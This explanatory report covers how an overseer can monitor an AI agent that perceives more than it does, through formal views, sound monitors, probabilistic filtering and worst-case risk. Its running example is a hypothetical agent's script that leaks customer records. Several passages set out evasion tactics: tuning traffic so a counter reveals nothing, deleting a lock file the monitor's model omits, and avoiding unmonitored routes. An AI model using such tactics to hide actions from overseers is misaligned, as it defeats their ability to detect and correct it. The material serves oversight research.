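# Monitoring an AI agent that can perceive more of the world than its overseer

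## Agents, overseers and what each can observe

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model connected to tools, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, opening web pages and calling other software. An overseer, which may be a person, a company or another program, judges whether the agent acts acceptably and steps in if it does not. The overseer rarely watches every action itself and instead relies on a monitor, a procedure that turns whatever evidence reaches the overseer into a verdict or an estimate of risk.

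The agent usually has more evidence than the monitor. It reads files whose contents are never logged, receives replies from servers the overseer doesn't know about, and works with program states that vanish when a process ends. Long before language models existed, engineers had to infer hidden faults in factories and networks from a few sensors, and much of their mathematics carries over. Unlike those faults, however, an agent's conduct might depend on what its monitor can detect.

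### A script, a log and a counter

For example, a company might use an agent to process its customer records. Each job consists of several batches, and the agent runs the same helper script for every batch. The overseer has two sources of information, or channels. A command log lists each command the agent issues, and a network counter reports once per batch whether outgoing traffic is high or low. The agent sees both channels, the contents of the script and every host the script contacts. The overseer wants to know whether the script sends customer records to a host outside the company, but neither channel shows this directly. Such an event, which matters to the overseer but does not appear in its evidence, is called a hidden event.

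This set-up is realistic. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an agent runs a helper script that reads private keys and uploads them, the agent's own record contains one command and nothing about the files or hosts involved.

Suppose the script sends records outside in 2% of jobs, and that in these leaking jobs it does so with every batch. For each batch, the counter reads high with probability 0.9 in a leaking job and 0.1 in a clean one, because a software update or a large legitimate query also produces traffic. Given the type of job, the readings for different batches are independent. The 2% is a frequency that an audit of old jobs might yield. It applies to an agent that does not adjust its behaviour to the counter, and we could infer little from it about an agent that does.

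### Traces, views and knowledge

A trace is the full sequence of events in one run. In a job with a single batch, the agent opens the customer file (*open*), runs the script (*run*) and closes the job (*close*), and the log shows all three events. The counter gives a reading (*high* or *low*). In a leaking job, the script also sends the records out (*send*), which neither the log nor the counter shows. Either reading can occur with or without a leak, so there are four possible traces.

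| Job | Trace | What the overseer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, low reading | open, run, low, close | open, run, low, close |
| Leaking, low reading | open, run, send, low, close | open, run, low, close |
| Clean, high reading | open, run, high, close | open, run, high, close |
| Leaking, high reading | open, run, send, high, close | open, run, high, close |

The overseer's system model is the set of traces it assumes to be possible. For an agent, this set has to include every behaviour the agent could choose.

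A party's view is the part of a trace it can observe. An observation function, obs, maps each trace *t* to that view. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (Yin, 2019) uses the simplest such function, which deletes the unobservable events and keeps the rest in order. Deleting *send* from each trace gives the last column of the table. Two traces *t* and *t′* are indistinguishable to a party when obs(*t*) = obs(*t′*). For the overseer, the clean and leaking jobs are indistinguishable when they have the same reading, whether high or low.

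The same framework can handle a noisy counter, because the reading is itself an event in the trace, and the overseer sees that event without error. Yin (2026), in *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems*, notes that unreliable observation can typically be reduced to reliable observation by enlarging the model in a similar way.

An overseer may or may not notice that a step has happened when it cannot see what the step was. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, assumes by default that it does notice, so every hidden step leaves a blank in its view. Under that assumption, the leaking job with a high reading would look like *open, run, blank, high, close*. The clean job has no blank, so the overseer could catch every leak by counting steps. This would fail if clean runs also had a hidden step in the same place, such as writing a temporary file. The company's overseer sees no blanks, because neither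 the log nor the counter registers the script's internal steps.

With these pieces it is possible to say exactly what an observer knows. Let *L* be the system model and *u* the view so far. The traces that fit are

Poss(*u*) = { *t* in *L* : obs(*t*) = *u* }.

The overseer knows a statement if the statement is true in every trace in Poss(*u*). This is the definition Bollig uses, and it implies nothing about minds. Suppose a leaking job ends with the counter at high. Two traces fit the overseer's view. The script ran in both, so the overseer knows that it ran. Only one contains *send*, so the overseer does not know whether records went out. The agent's view of the same job is the whole trace, which only one trace fits, so the agent knows that records went out.

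More batches do not change this. With *n* batches there are 2ⁿ possible sequences of readings, and each sequence fits exactly one clean trace and one leaking trace. Ten high readings in a row make a leak overwhelmingly likely, but the clean trace is still possible, so the overseer does not know in the strict sense that there is a leak. A monitor has to handle both high probability and strict knowledge, because a very high probability is enough for some decisions, while for others someone will want proof.

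Sometimes an observer can use a later event to work out which state the system was in earlier. In a small example from Yin's 2019 tutorial, an observer who has seen the event *a* twice cannot tell which of two states the system is in. If the next visible event is *c*, the observer can rule out one of them, because *c* cannot occur there. The company could likewise identify a leaking script afterwards if such a script always left behind a lock file that the agent had to delete with a logged command. Engineers call a system diagnosable if such a clue always appears within a limited number of steps.

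Knowledge also depends on the system model. Suppose the overseer becomes convinced that legitimate traffic could never push the counter to high. The clean trace with a high reading is then removed from *L*, so a high reading fits only one trace, and the overseer knows that records went out. This knowledge comes from the new assumption, since the overseer's channels are the same as before. If the assumption is wrong, and the machine pushes the counter to high one night by fetching an update, the overseer wrongly concludes that records went out. In Bollig's logic whatever an observer knows is true, but only because the real trace belongs to the model by stipulation. An agent that can do things nobody thought to list breaks that stipulation. The safe extreme is to allow every conceivable sequence of events, which is how Bollig describes classical runtime monitoring, but an overseer with so permissive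 a model can rule out almost nothing and knows little beyond what it sees.

### Finer views and incomparable ones

One view is finer than another if it distinguishes all the situations the other does, and more. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes a view as a way of sorting situations into cells, where two situations share a cell if they look the same. The overseer sorts the four traces into two cells, one for each reading, while the agent puts each trace in its own cell. Each of the agent's cells lies inside one of the overseer's, so the agent's view is finer.

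Besides having more facts, the agent can work out the overseer's view by removing *send* from its own. The overseer cannot work out the agent's view in return. Mahran proves more generally that a party with a finer view can behave exactly as if it saw no more than a party with a coarser one, but the coarser party cannot act on distinctions it does not make. An agent in this position could tell in advance which of its actions would leave the overseer's evidence unchanged.

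Bollig constructs a case in which one observer does not know a fact but knows that another observer does. The company, as overseer, is in the same position. It does not know whether records went out, but it knows from its system model alone that the agent knows. This gives the company a reason to ask the agent, but does not settle whether it should believe the answer.

Two views can also be incomparable, meaning that neither is finer than the other. Suppose the counter is on a separate machine that the agent cannot read. The agent still sees every host the script contacts, so it can tell a leaking job from a clean one, but it no longer learns whether the counter read high or low. Its cells are now {clean/low, clean/high} and {leaking/low, leaking/high}, while the overseer's are {clean/low, leaking/low} and {clean/high, leaking/high}. Each view separates pairs of traces that the other groups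 together. Someone with both records could always identify the trace.

Sealing the counter hides its readings from the agent but does not improve the overseer's evidence. An agent that can read the counter knows after each batch whether the overseer has received a high reading. If the counter is sealed, the agent can only expect a leaking batch to give a high reading nine times in ten.

Mahran expects incomparable views to be the usual case, and for real deployments that seems right. An agent knows things its overseer does not, but the overseer may have server logs or records of other agents' runs that the agent never sees, or may know that today's job is a test. Assuming that the agent perceives more is therefore often a simplification, though a useful one, and it is the case theory handles best. Yin's 2026 overview covers a related problem, in which a controller must keep a secret from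 an outside observer. It finds that existing solutions often require the two parties to see the same things, or one of them to see strictly more. Incomparable observations remain an open problem there.

### Seeing less and understanding less

A monitor computes its output from the view, so it must treat indistinguishable traces alike. Mahran states this as a lemma and proves it in one line by noting that any function of the percept gives the same value for two situations with the same percept. When a one-batch job gives a high reading, the monitor must therefore return the same verdict, *satisfied*, *violated* or *unknown*, whether the job is leaking or clean. *Violated* is a false alarm for the clean job, and *satisfied* is a miss for the leaking one. *Unknown* avoids both errors but does not detect the leak. A monitor that chooses at random gives each verdict with the same probability for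 both jobs. A more intelligent monitor with the same view has the same limits.

In the reverse case, the overseer sees everything the agent sees, including the script and hosts, but is weak. Suppose the script is two thousand lines long and the upload is in a function whose name suggests error reporting. The clean and leaking jobs now look different because their lists of hosts differ, but the overseer still passes the leak because it does not recognise what it is reading. This illustrates Mahran's point about competence, that telling two cases apart is necessary but not sufficient for judging both correctly.

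The clever overseer with the poor view has an information gap, while the weak overseer with the full view has a capability gap. The clever overseer can at least recognize that its evidence leaves the question open and report *unknown* with sensible odds, whereas the weak one may be confidently wrong. A list of contacted hosts would close the information gap but do little for the weak overseer, which already has the list and needs a better monitor.

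Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) formalize a similar division in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They study monitors that read a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. They first define an ideal monitor that makes the best possible use of the prompt and the reasoning. Its accuracy can exceed that of an ideal monitor with only the prompt by at most √(2*I*), where *I* is the mutual information between the reasoning and the monitored property, given the prompt. Mutual information measures how much one reveals about the other. If *I* is zero, reading the reasoning doesn't help any monitor. They then separately bound how far a real monitor can fall short of the ideal one. They use "information gap" for a monitor's failure to interpret reasoning it can read, which this report calls a capability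 gap.

The two gaps also interact, because how much an overseer gains from being more capable seems to depend on what it can observe. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) varied how much reasoning a monitor did before judging the same agent, o4-mini. Monitoring improved faster with extra reasoning when the monitor could read the agent's chain of thought than when it could see only the actions and the answer.

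Experiments on debate show why it matters whether an overseer lacks information or capability. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge, usually weaker, picks one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks. In some, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the rest, the judge had the same material as the debaters but was a weaker model. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the judge lacked the article, but gave a small advantage or none on the other tasks.

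This result is consistent with the lemma, because the debate gave the judge some of the missing information. The debaters quoted passages from the article, and a tool confirmed to the judge that the quotations were genuine. Judges who could read the article themselves still did better.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the debaters had no privileged access to the answers but were more capable than the judges. The debaters ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and the judges were either people without expertise in the subject or weaker models. Debate raised the accuracy of the human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Results for the model judges were mixed. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop just short of conventional statistical significance. So a judge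 may gain nothing from further argument even when the debaters aren't hiding anything from it. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of ability, because people who have never heard of a technology lack facts about it as well as skill. Outside the laboratory, gaps in knowledge and ability will often occur together in this way.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the best-known thought experiment on the subject. An AI system operates the SmartVault, a building full of machinery for protecting a diamond. People judge the system's plans by what a camera is predicted to show. Under some plans, a thief would tamper with the camera and it would still show a perfect picture of a diamond. To predict that picture correctly, the prediction model must in some sense represent the tampering.

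More cameras would narrow the information gap. In a report published by the Alignment Research Center, Christiano and colleagues favour having many sensors but do not want to depend on them, since a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool them all. The center's announcement describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The network may contain the fact the overseer is missing, but in a form that no overseer can read. Training a model to report such facts is a separate problem.

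### Where the ideas come from

The vocabulary of traces and views comes largely from the study of discrete-event systems, models that change state when events occur, such as a machine breaking down or a message arriving. Yin credits Ramadge and Wonham with supervisory control, the theory of steering such a system by disabling some of its events. Papers on controlling these systems from partial observations were appearing by 1988. According to *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018), researchers in the 1990s built a theory of diagnosis, which explains how to deduce from a formal model and a stream of observations that an unobservable event has occurred.

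Work on opacity followed about ten years later, with the opposite goal. The observer is an intruder, and the designer wants to keep the secret event hidden. An overseer can use the same mathematics, but a proof that the event stays hidden is a bad result for the overseer.

Runtime verification, a computer science technique, checks a program's behaviour as it runs, and can do so even when nobody has a complete model of the program. Bollig uses epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, to bring together diagnosis, opacity and monitoring. The definition of "knows" given above belongs to that tradition. The 2021 report on latent knowledge then extended the question to machine learning, where the party with the finer view may be a trained network.

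The company's overseer first needs a way to compute verdicts from its incomplete record. Where the verdict stays unknown, it needs a way to estimate the risk, and preferably to predict a violation before it happens. Even the best monitor will make some errors, so the next task is to find out how many are unavoidable. The questions after that are what the agent learns when people who see less than it does grade its work, and when it should report, ask or defer. Measurements on language-model agents then show how much real monitors miss, which informs the final decision about what to observe and what guarantees to require.

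## Computing verdicts from an incomplete record

If the company's system model is correct, the company can build a monitor whose definite verdicts are always true. Computer scientists call such a monitor sound. The monitor starts with every complete trace in the model. After each observation, it removes the traces that would have produced different observations by that point. It returns *violated* when every remaining trace breaks the rule, *satisfied* when every remaining trace obeys it, and *unknown* otherwise. Bollig also defines the three verdicts by what the observer knows about the rule at that moment.

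### A two-batch job, step by step

With only the log and the counter, this procedure returns *unknown* forever, because every sequence of readings fits one clean trace and one leaking trace. So suppose that leaking scripts, and only those, leave behind the lock file mentioned earlier, so that the agent has to issue a logged *delete* command before it can close the job. In a job with two batches, the two kinds of trace are then:

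- clean: open, run, reading, run, reading, close
- leaking: open, run, send, reading, run, send, reading, delete, close

Each of the two readings can be high or low, so the model contains four clean traces and four leaking ones. The rule is that *send* never happens. The table follows a leaking job with two high readings. One monitor receives the overseer's view and the other the agent's.

| Event | Traces left (overseer's view) | Verdict | Traces left (agent's view) | Verdict |
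|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | 8 | unknown | 8 | unknown |
| run | 8 | unknown | 8 | unknown |
| send | 8 | unknown | 4 | violated |
| high | 4 | unknown | 2 | violated |
| run | 4 | unknown | 2 | violated |
| send | 4 | unknown | 2 | violated |
| high | 2 | unknown | 1 | violated |
| delete | 1 | violated | 1 | violated |
| close | 1 | violated | 1 | violated |

The overseer's monitor detects the leak five events later than the monitor with the agent's view, when both batches have gone out. In a clean job, the monitor with the agent's view returns *satisfied* at the first reading, since a leaking script would have sent something by then. The overseer's monitor can't return *satisfied* until *close*, which shows that no *delete* is coming.

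Listing whole traces soon becomes impractical, because a job with *n* batches has 2ⁿ⁺¹ of them. A monitor can instead track situations, each of which records just enough of the past to determine what can happen next. In this model, a job just after a reading is always between batches and either clean or leaking, so only two situations are possible however many readings came before. At each observation, the monitor starts from every situation in its set, follows any hidden events that could have come next and then the observed event, and keeps the resulting situations. The company can work out in advance which situations can still lead to a broken rule and which can still lead to an obeyed one, so the monitor only has to look up the verdict.

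The monitor can still become very large. A system with *N* situations has 2ᴺ − 1 non-empty sets of situations. If engineers build the monitor in advance with one state per set, thirty situations could require over a billion states. Computing each set only when it is needed avoids building the whole machine but adds work during the run. The rule also adds to the size. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, note that the standard construction from a formula in temporal logic, a language for rules about sequences of events, can produce a machine whose size is doubly exponential in the formula's length, though most formulas are short. Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*, describe a monitor that must also track possible clock values. The description of its current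 set can grow exponentially with the number of observations, even if no event is hidden.

### Why a poorer view delays verdicts but never reverses them

The pattern in the table holds for every system. Suppose two monitors use the same system model, the real trace belongs to that model, and the agent's view is finer than the overseer's. Let *A* be the set of complete traces that fit the agent's view, and *O* the set of those that fit the overseer's.

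1. Traces that look the same to the agent also look the same to the overseer, by the definition of a finer view. So every trace in *A* is also in *O*.
2. The real trace is in both sets, because it belongs to the model and produced both views. Neither set is ever empty.
3. If the overseer's monitor returns *violated*, every trace in *O* breaks the rule. Every trace in *A* then breaks it too, so the monitor with the agent's view also returns *violated*. The same argument works for *satisfied*.
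4. A new observation can remove traces from a set but cannot add any. If all the traces in a set agreed before, those that remain still agree, so a definite verdict is permanent.

Whenever the overseer's monitor has a definite verdict, the monitor with the agent's view has the same one. When the monitor with the agent's view reaches a definite verdict, the overseer's monitor may reach it at the same time, later or never, but cannot reach the opposite one. The proof puts no limit on the delay. Without the lock file, the overseer's monitor would never reach a verdict.

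Cimatti and colleagues prove a version of this result for systems with real-time rules, and show that weakening the assumptions about the system has the same effect as making the observations coarser. To allow for a mistaken model, they add a fourth verdict, *out of model*, which their monitor returns when no trace in the model fits the record. A verdict of *satisfied* or *violated* can then change, but only to *out of model*.

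### Where wrong verdicts come from

A sound monitor returns a wrong verdict only if a premise of the proof is false. Many monitors used in practice are not sound, because they assume that anything missing from the record did not happen. A simple monitor for the company's rule would search the log for *send*, find no such entry and return *satisfied* when the job closes, so it would pass every leaking job.

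Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, give an example with a simulated rover that inspects barrels in a nuclear facility. The monitor cannot always tell a cut in a barrel from a rust stain, or one kind of radiation from another, and it leaves such unclear facts out of its record. The rover finds a cut in the first barrel while gamma radiation is present, moves on to the second barrel and heads back to base. A standard monitor treats facts missing from the record as false, so it wrongly confirms that the rover moved on from an uncut barrel, and wrongly reports that the rover broke a rule against aborting its mission when there is no gamma radiation.

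Errors also arise when the system model omits something the agent can do. Suppose the leaking script deletes its own lock file, an action the model leaves out. The log and the counter then show *open, run, high, run, high, close*. In the model, only a clean trace fits this record, so the overseer's monitor returns *satisfied*. A monitor with the agent's view and a correct model returns *violated* for the same job. The verdicts could not conflict if both monitors used a correct model.

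An *out of model* verdict would help if the log contained something the model rules out, such as two *delete* commands in one job. It doesn't help here because the record exactly matches a clean trace. An agent that knew the model could try to produce such a record. The company can repair the model by including scripts that delete their own lock files. After the repair, a *delete* command still proves a leak, but the monitor returns *unknown* for every job without one.

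### Stating assumptions about the system

The lock file helps the overseer only because the model links something hidden to something visible. Cimatti and colleagues have engineers state such links as explicit assumptions, separate from the rule. In one of their examples, the rule requires an event *a* within the first 10 time units and forbids an event *b*, which the monitor never sees, during the first 20. Suppose *a* is a logged command that shuts off the network for ten minutes, and *b* is an upload. The assumption is that no upload can happen in the first minute or within ten minutes of a shutdown.

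The log's timestamps are imprecise. They place one shutdown at minute 0, another between minutes 6 and 7, and a third between minutes 15 and 16. If each shutdown is assumed to block uploads for 10 minutes, the first rules out uploads until minute 10, the second until at least minute 16, and the third until at least minute 25. The monitor can therefore return *satisfied* at minute 16, four minutes before the period ends, with no direct evidence about uploads. Without the assumption, it would have to return *unknown*. However, if the shutdown command sometimes fails silently, the same reasoning can give a wrong verdict.

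Cimatti and colleagues implemented the method on top of UPPAAL, a tool for analysing timed systems, and tried it on three proof-of-concept cases. They used a sequence of tasks, some hidden, to show that assumptions can lead to earlier verdicts and to measure how hidden events affect the time the monitor needs for each verdict. They used a conveyor belt to show that a monitor can check a rule about facts it never observes, and a scheduling problem to measure how the size of the model affects speed. The cases show that the method is feasible, but the researchers took the assumptions as given. For an AI agent, justifying the assumptions is likely to be harder than computing with them.

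### Reconstructing unseen actions

An overseer can sometimes infer an action it missed from the action's effects. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) develops this into a general method. In the paper's example, three robots move between offices along corridors, some of which have cameras. A robot may not enter an office occupied by another robot. Robot 1 starts in office A, robot 2 in D and robot 3 in E. A camera records robot 1 moving from A to B, while the other two move unseen.

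At the next step a camera records robot 3 leaving A, so robot 3 must have just moved there from E. Robot 1 occupied A at the start of that move, so robot 3 broke the rule. Robot 2 could only have gone to A or E. Other robots occupied both, so it broke the rule too, although the monitor cannot tell which way it went. A monitor that relies only on recorded moves misses both violations. Criado and Such call robot 3's violation "identified" and robot 2's "discovered".

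The paper compares two ways of computing verdicts from an incomplete record. Full reconstruction lists every combination of unseen moves that fits the evidence and accepts the moves that appear in all of them. This can take exponential time. Approximate reconstruction considers each unseen robot separately, which takes polynomial time. It accepts a move when the robot had no other option, and it reports a violation when the rule forbade every move the robot could have made.

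Full reconstruction, as they define it, finds robot 3's violation but not robot 2's, because no single move by robot 2 appears in every explanation. The set-of-possibilities monitor would find both, because it checks whether the rule is broken in every explanation, even if by different moves.

Criado and Such tested the methods in simulations of 100 steps, each repeated 100 times, with random corridors, cameras and moves. The table shows the share of violations that each monitor detected in small scenarios, with 3 to 10 offices and 2 to 5 robots.

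| Ratio of cameras to corridors | Recorded moves only | Full reconstruction | Approximate: identified + discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% + 0% |
| 20% | 16% | 32% | 32% + 6% |
| 40% | 32% | 68% | 67% + 5% |
| 60% | 56% | 88% | 88% + 3% |
| 80% | 76% | 99% | 99% + 0% |

With cameras covering 40% of corridors, reconstruction more than doubled the detection rate. The gain was smaller in scenarios with up to 500 offices and 250 robots, where full reconstruction was usually too slow to run. At the same coverage, approximate reconstruction found 52% of violations in these scenarios, compared with 31% from recorded moves alone. Further simulations used randomly generated rules and actions that could depend on one another. With up to five agents and a 40% chance of observing each action, the monitor detected 32% of violations from recorded actions alone, 45% with approximate reconstruction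 and 56% with full reconstruction.

These robots moved at random. An agent trying to hide a violation could choose unmonitored corridors and avoid leaving effects that a camera would later pick up, so I expect reconstruction to help less against such an agent. The method also assumes that actions have predictable effects and that only the agents' actions change the state of the world. A company's computer system rarely meets the second condition, because updates and background processes also change its state.

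### Marking facts as unknown

Ferrando and Malvone correct the rover's wrong verdicts without a model of the rover. Their monitor records each fact as true or false, and leaves it out only when its value is unknown. When the monitor cannot tell several facts apart, it records their values only if they are all the same. For example, if there is neither a cut nor a rust stain, it can record both as absent. The rule's formula then refers explicitly to recorded truths and recorded falsehoods, so a missing fact no longer counts as false.

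On the rover's trace, this monitor replaces both wrong verdicts with forms of *unknown*. It has six possible outputs. Three are *satisfied*, *violated* and plain *unknown*. The fourth means that, in the monitor's view, the rule can no longer turn out violated, and the fifth that it can no longer turn out satisfied. The sixth, *undefined*, means that neither outcome is possible any more. Ferrando and Malvone prove that if this monitor returns *satisfied* or *violated*, a monitor with full information returns the same verdict.

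This caution makes the monitor less informative than one that tracks possibilities. For example, robot 2 went to either A or E, so "it went to A" and "it went to E" are both unknown. A monitor that computes the value of "it went to A or E" from those two values also gets *unknown*, though the statement is certainly true. In the company's case, explicit unknowns would stop the simple monitor from passing leaking jobs, but they would not let it infer a leak from a *delete* command. Explicit unknowns suit an overseer that does not trust any detailed system model.

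The experiments also covered a "rational" version of the monitor, which chooses which facts to observe within a limited budget. Ferrando and Malvone tested four ways of valuing the facts, each on the same 10,000 random formulas and 100 random traces, for a million runs each. About 45% of runs ended in *satisfied* or *violated* under every valuation. The share of *undefined* results varied more, from 3.0% with a baseline that valued all facts equally to 1.7% with the best alternative. Because the formulas and traces were random, the 45% doesn't indicate how often a real overseer would get an answer. Building the monitor took time exponential in the size of the formula, but checking a trace, which matters more during a run, took time proportional to the trace's length.

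### Allowing for bounded sensor error

So far each observation has been either present or missing, but a sensor may also report a number that is slightly wrong. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) studies systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, such as aircraft and trains. It assumes that a reading differs from the true value by at most a known amount Δ. Its monitor accepts a series of readings if some series of true values within Δ of them fits the model.

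In one example, an aircraft measures the constant speed of another with an error of at most Δ = 0.1. A monitor that compares each reading only with the previous one has to accept differences of up to 0.2, because the two errors can go in opposite directions. It would therefore accept readings of 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8, although no constant speed explains all three. The first reading puts the speed between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second narrows this to between 0.55 and 0.6, but the third requires a speed of at least 0.7. A monitor that carries the range forward detects this inconsistency at the third reading. It works like the monitor that tracks possible traces, except that it can store its whole set of possible speeds as two numbers.

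Mitsch and Platzer simulated several systems with random sensor errors, in most cases averaging the results over 100 runs of 50 steps. For a water tank, 94% of the steps that the monitor accepted fit the model, and it accepted 93% of the steps that fit. For a train controller, the figures were 100% and 98%. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly.

They also prove safety guarantees for systems whose controllers leave enough margin for error, provided that no sensor ever exceeds its error bound. The company could use such a bound if its counter reported megabytes. If clean batches never sent more than 5 MB and the counter was accurate to within 1 MB, a reading of 7 MB would prove that the job was not clean. The actual counter reports only high or low, and both clean and unclean jobs can produce either reading, so no error bound helps.

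### Giving up on a definite verdict

An *unknown* verdict can mean that the monitor needs to wait for more evidence, or that no evidence will settle the question. Ferrando and Cardoso separate these cases with a different fourth verdict, *give up*. After engineers build the monitor as a machine, a program checks whether any path from each *unknown* state leads to *satisfied* or *violated*. If none does, the program relabels the state *give up*. The check takes polynomial time in the size of the machine, which may be very large.

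Their main example is another rover, which may carry on while radiation is low. If radiation becomes high, it must eventually go for decontamination. If radiation becomes medium, it must keep returning to inspect the tanks forever. The monitor for this rule has three *unknown* states. After high radiation, the monitor can still reach a verdict if the rover moves to decontamination. After medium radiation, it can never reach one, because no finite record can prove whether the rover will keep returning, so only that state becomes *give up*. Standard practice is to reject the whole rule as not monitorable, but this monitor can still check the rest of it. Ferrando and Cardoso demonstrate the method on examples like this one and do not measure its performance.

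The same check works for their rover example, where the obstacle is a rule about an endless future, and for the company, where the obstacle is its poor view. The company's monitor should keep waiting until the job closes if the model includes the lock file, but it could return *give up* before the first batch if the model leaves the file out. The company should still keep the counter readings, because they change the estimated odds of a leak even when they aren't enough to prove one.

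## Estimating risk while the verdict is unknown

Without the lock file, the company's monitor returns *unknown* after ten low readings and also after ten high ones. To treat these jobs differently, the overseer needs both the verdict and the probability that records went out, given the observations so far. Calculating that probability requires a system model that includes how likely each trace is, as well as which traces are possible.

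### Filtering with a hidden Markov model

The standard model for this purpose is a hidden Markov model. It has four parts:

- a set of hidden states, one of which the system is in at each step
- the probability of starting in each state
- the transition probabilities P(*s*, *s′*), each the chance of moving from state *s* to state *s′* in one step
- the observation probabilities O(*s*, *z*), each the chance that the overseer sees *z* when the system is in state *s*

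The company's model has two states, clean and leaking, with starting probabilities of 98% and 2%. The probability of a high reading is 0.1 in the clean state and 0.9 in the leaking state. A job never changes type, so each state transitions only to itself.

The monitor's belief, *b*, assigns a probability to each state. When a new observation *z* arrives, the monitor computes

b′(*s′*) = O(*s′*, *z*) × Σ b(*s*) P(*s*, *s′*) / *N*

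The sum runs over all states *s*, and *N* is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For the first observation, the starting probability of *s′* replaces the sum. This procedure, called filtering or the forward algorithm, stores one number per state, however long the record gets.

After one high reading, the leaking state has a weight of 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 and the clean state has a weight of 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098, so the probability of a leak is 0.018/0.116, or about 15.5%. Repeating the calculation from 15.5% after a second high reading gives about 62%. Working with odds is quicker. They start at 1 to 49, and each high reading multiplies them by 9 while each low reading divides them by 9, so a high and a low reading cancel out. A third high reading would raise the probability to about 94%.

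The transition probabilities would matter if a clean script could turn into a leaking one. Suppose this happened between batches with probability 1%, perhaps through an automatic update. Two high readings would then put the probability that the script is leaking at 64%, and a long series of low readings would reduce it to about 0.13% but no further.

Filtering can also handle gaps in the record. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) credits Stoller and colleagues with an early use of hidden Markov models for this in runtime verification. In the paper's example, a Mars rover is due to receive a message from Earth every 30 minutes. While the rover operates autonomously, the message is a routine ping with probability 0.9, and otherwise an order to stop or change speed. If a message is lost, the monitor divides its probability estimate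 among the possible next states in the same proportions. For the company, a missing counter reading would leave the probability of a leak unchanged if readings go missing equally often in clean and leaking jobs. If the agent could suppress readings, a missing reading would itself be evidence.

### When the agent chooses how to behave

The 62% depends on knowing that a leaking batch gives a high reading nine times in ten. Suppose instead that 2% of scripts leak as before, but the agent controls how they run. By sending the records in small pieces or waiting for a quiet moment, it can set the chance of a high reading, *q*, anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 while sending. After two high readings, the probability of a leak is

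0.02*q*² / (0.02*q*² + 0.98 × 0.1²)

This is 2% if *q* is 0.1, 34% if *q* is 0.5 and 62% if *q* is 0.9. The table shows which conclusions different readings support if the agent can also change *q* between batches.

| Readings | Probability of a leak if *q* = 0.9 | Range if *q* can be 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| high | 15.5% | 2% to 15.5% |
| high, high | 62% | 2% to 62% |
| high, low | 2% | 0.2% to 15.5% |
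| low, low | 0.03% | 0.03% to 2% |

The overseer could average over *q* to get a single number, which is 38% after two high readings if all values are equally likely. But this assumes that the agent picks *q* at random, and an agent that wanted to hide a leak would pick 0.1, which makes the counter useless. Without knowing how often the agent picks each value, the overseer has to report the whole range of risk estimates, or its upper end if it must not understate the risk.

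Reporting the upper end can make a clean job look risky, because it counts every high reading in full and ignores every low one, as if the agent had known in advance which batches would read high. A clean job with ten batches has at least two high readings 26% of the time, and the worst case is then at least 62%. The worst case can be much lower if *q* has to stay the same throughout a job. Two high and eight low readings then support a probability of at most 3%. A worst-case estimate is informative only when something outside the agent's control limits what it can do. If the agent also decides whether to leak, the 2% no longer applies and the worst case is 100% whatever the counter shows.

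### Computing the worst case

*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) solves the general version of this problem. A Markov decision process is like a hidden Markov model, except that some states offer a choice of actions, each with its own transition probabilities. A scheduler is a rule for making these choices, and it may use randomness and the whole history. In the paper's main example, an aircraft comes in to land while an imprecise sensor tracks a vehicle near the runway. The model treats the vehicle's movements as choices because reliable frequencies for them may not exist.

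Each state *s* has a risk *r*(*s*). For the company, the risk is 1 if the state is leaking and 0 if it is clean, but it could also be the chance of a violation within the next few steps. Once a scheduler is fixed, filtering gives a belief over the states, and the risk of the record is the average of *r*(*s*) under that belief. The monitor has to decide whether this average exceeds a threshold for any scheduler.

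The obvious method is to update every belief that some scheduler could produce. These beliefs form a geometric shape, and the highest risk is always at one of its corners, so the monitor can discard the rest. For the company, the shape is a line from 2% to 62%, which has two corners. With more hidden states, however, the number of corners can grow exponentially. Junges and colleagues construct models with 2*n* + 1 states that have 2ⁿ corners after only three observations. Most of the states form *n* pairs, and a separate choice for each pair determines which of its two states holds the pair's share of the probability. With 61 states, the monitor would have to store over a billion beliefs.

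Junges and colleagues prove that in some models the monitor can't safely discard any corner, because for each one there is a continuation of the record in which dropping it would make the monitor understate the risk. Rounding small probabilities to zero is also unsafe, because in general the resulting error has no upper limit. In one of their examples, rounding 1/4 down to zero makes the next observation look impossible.

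Their tractable algorithm starts again from the whole record instead of carrying beliefs forward:

1. Make a copy of the model's states for each observation in the record, so that every path moves from one copy to the next.
2. Send any path that disagrees with the record back to the start.
3. From each state *s* in the last copy, move to an outcome called "bad" with probability *r*(*s*), scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and otherwise to "good".
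4. Find the scheduler that maximises the chance of ending in "bad".

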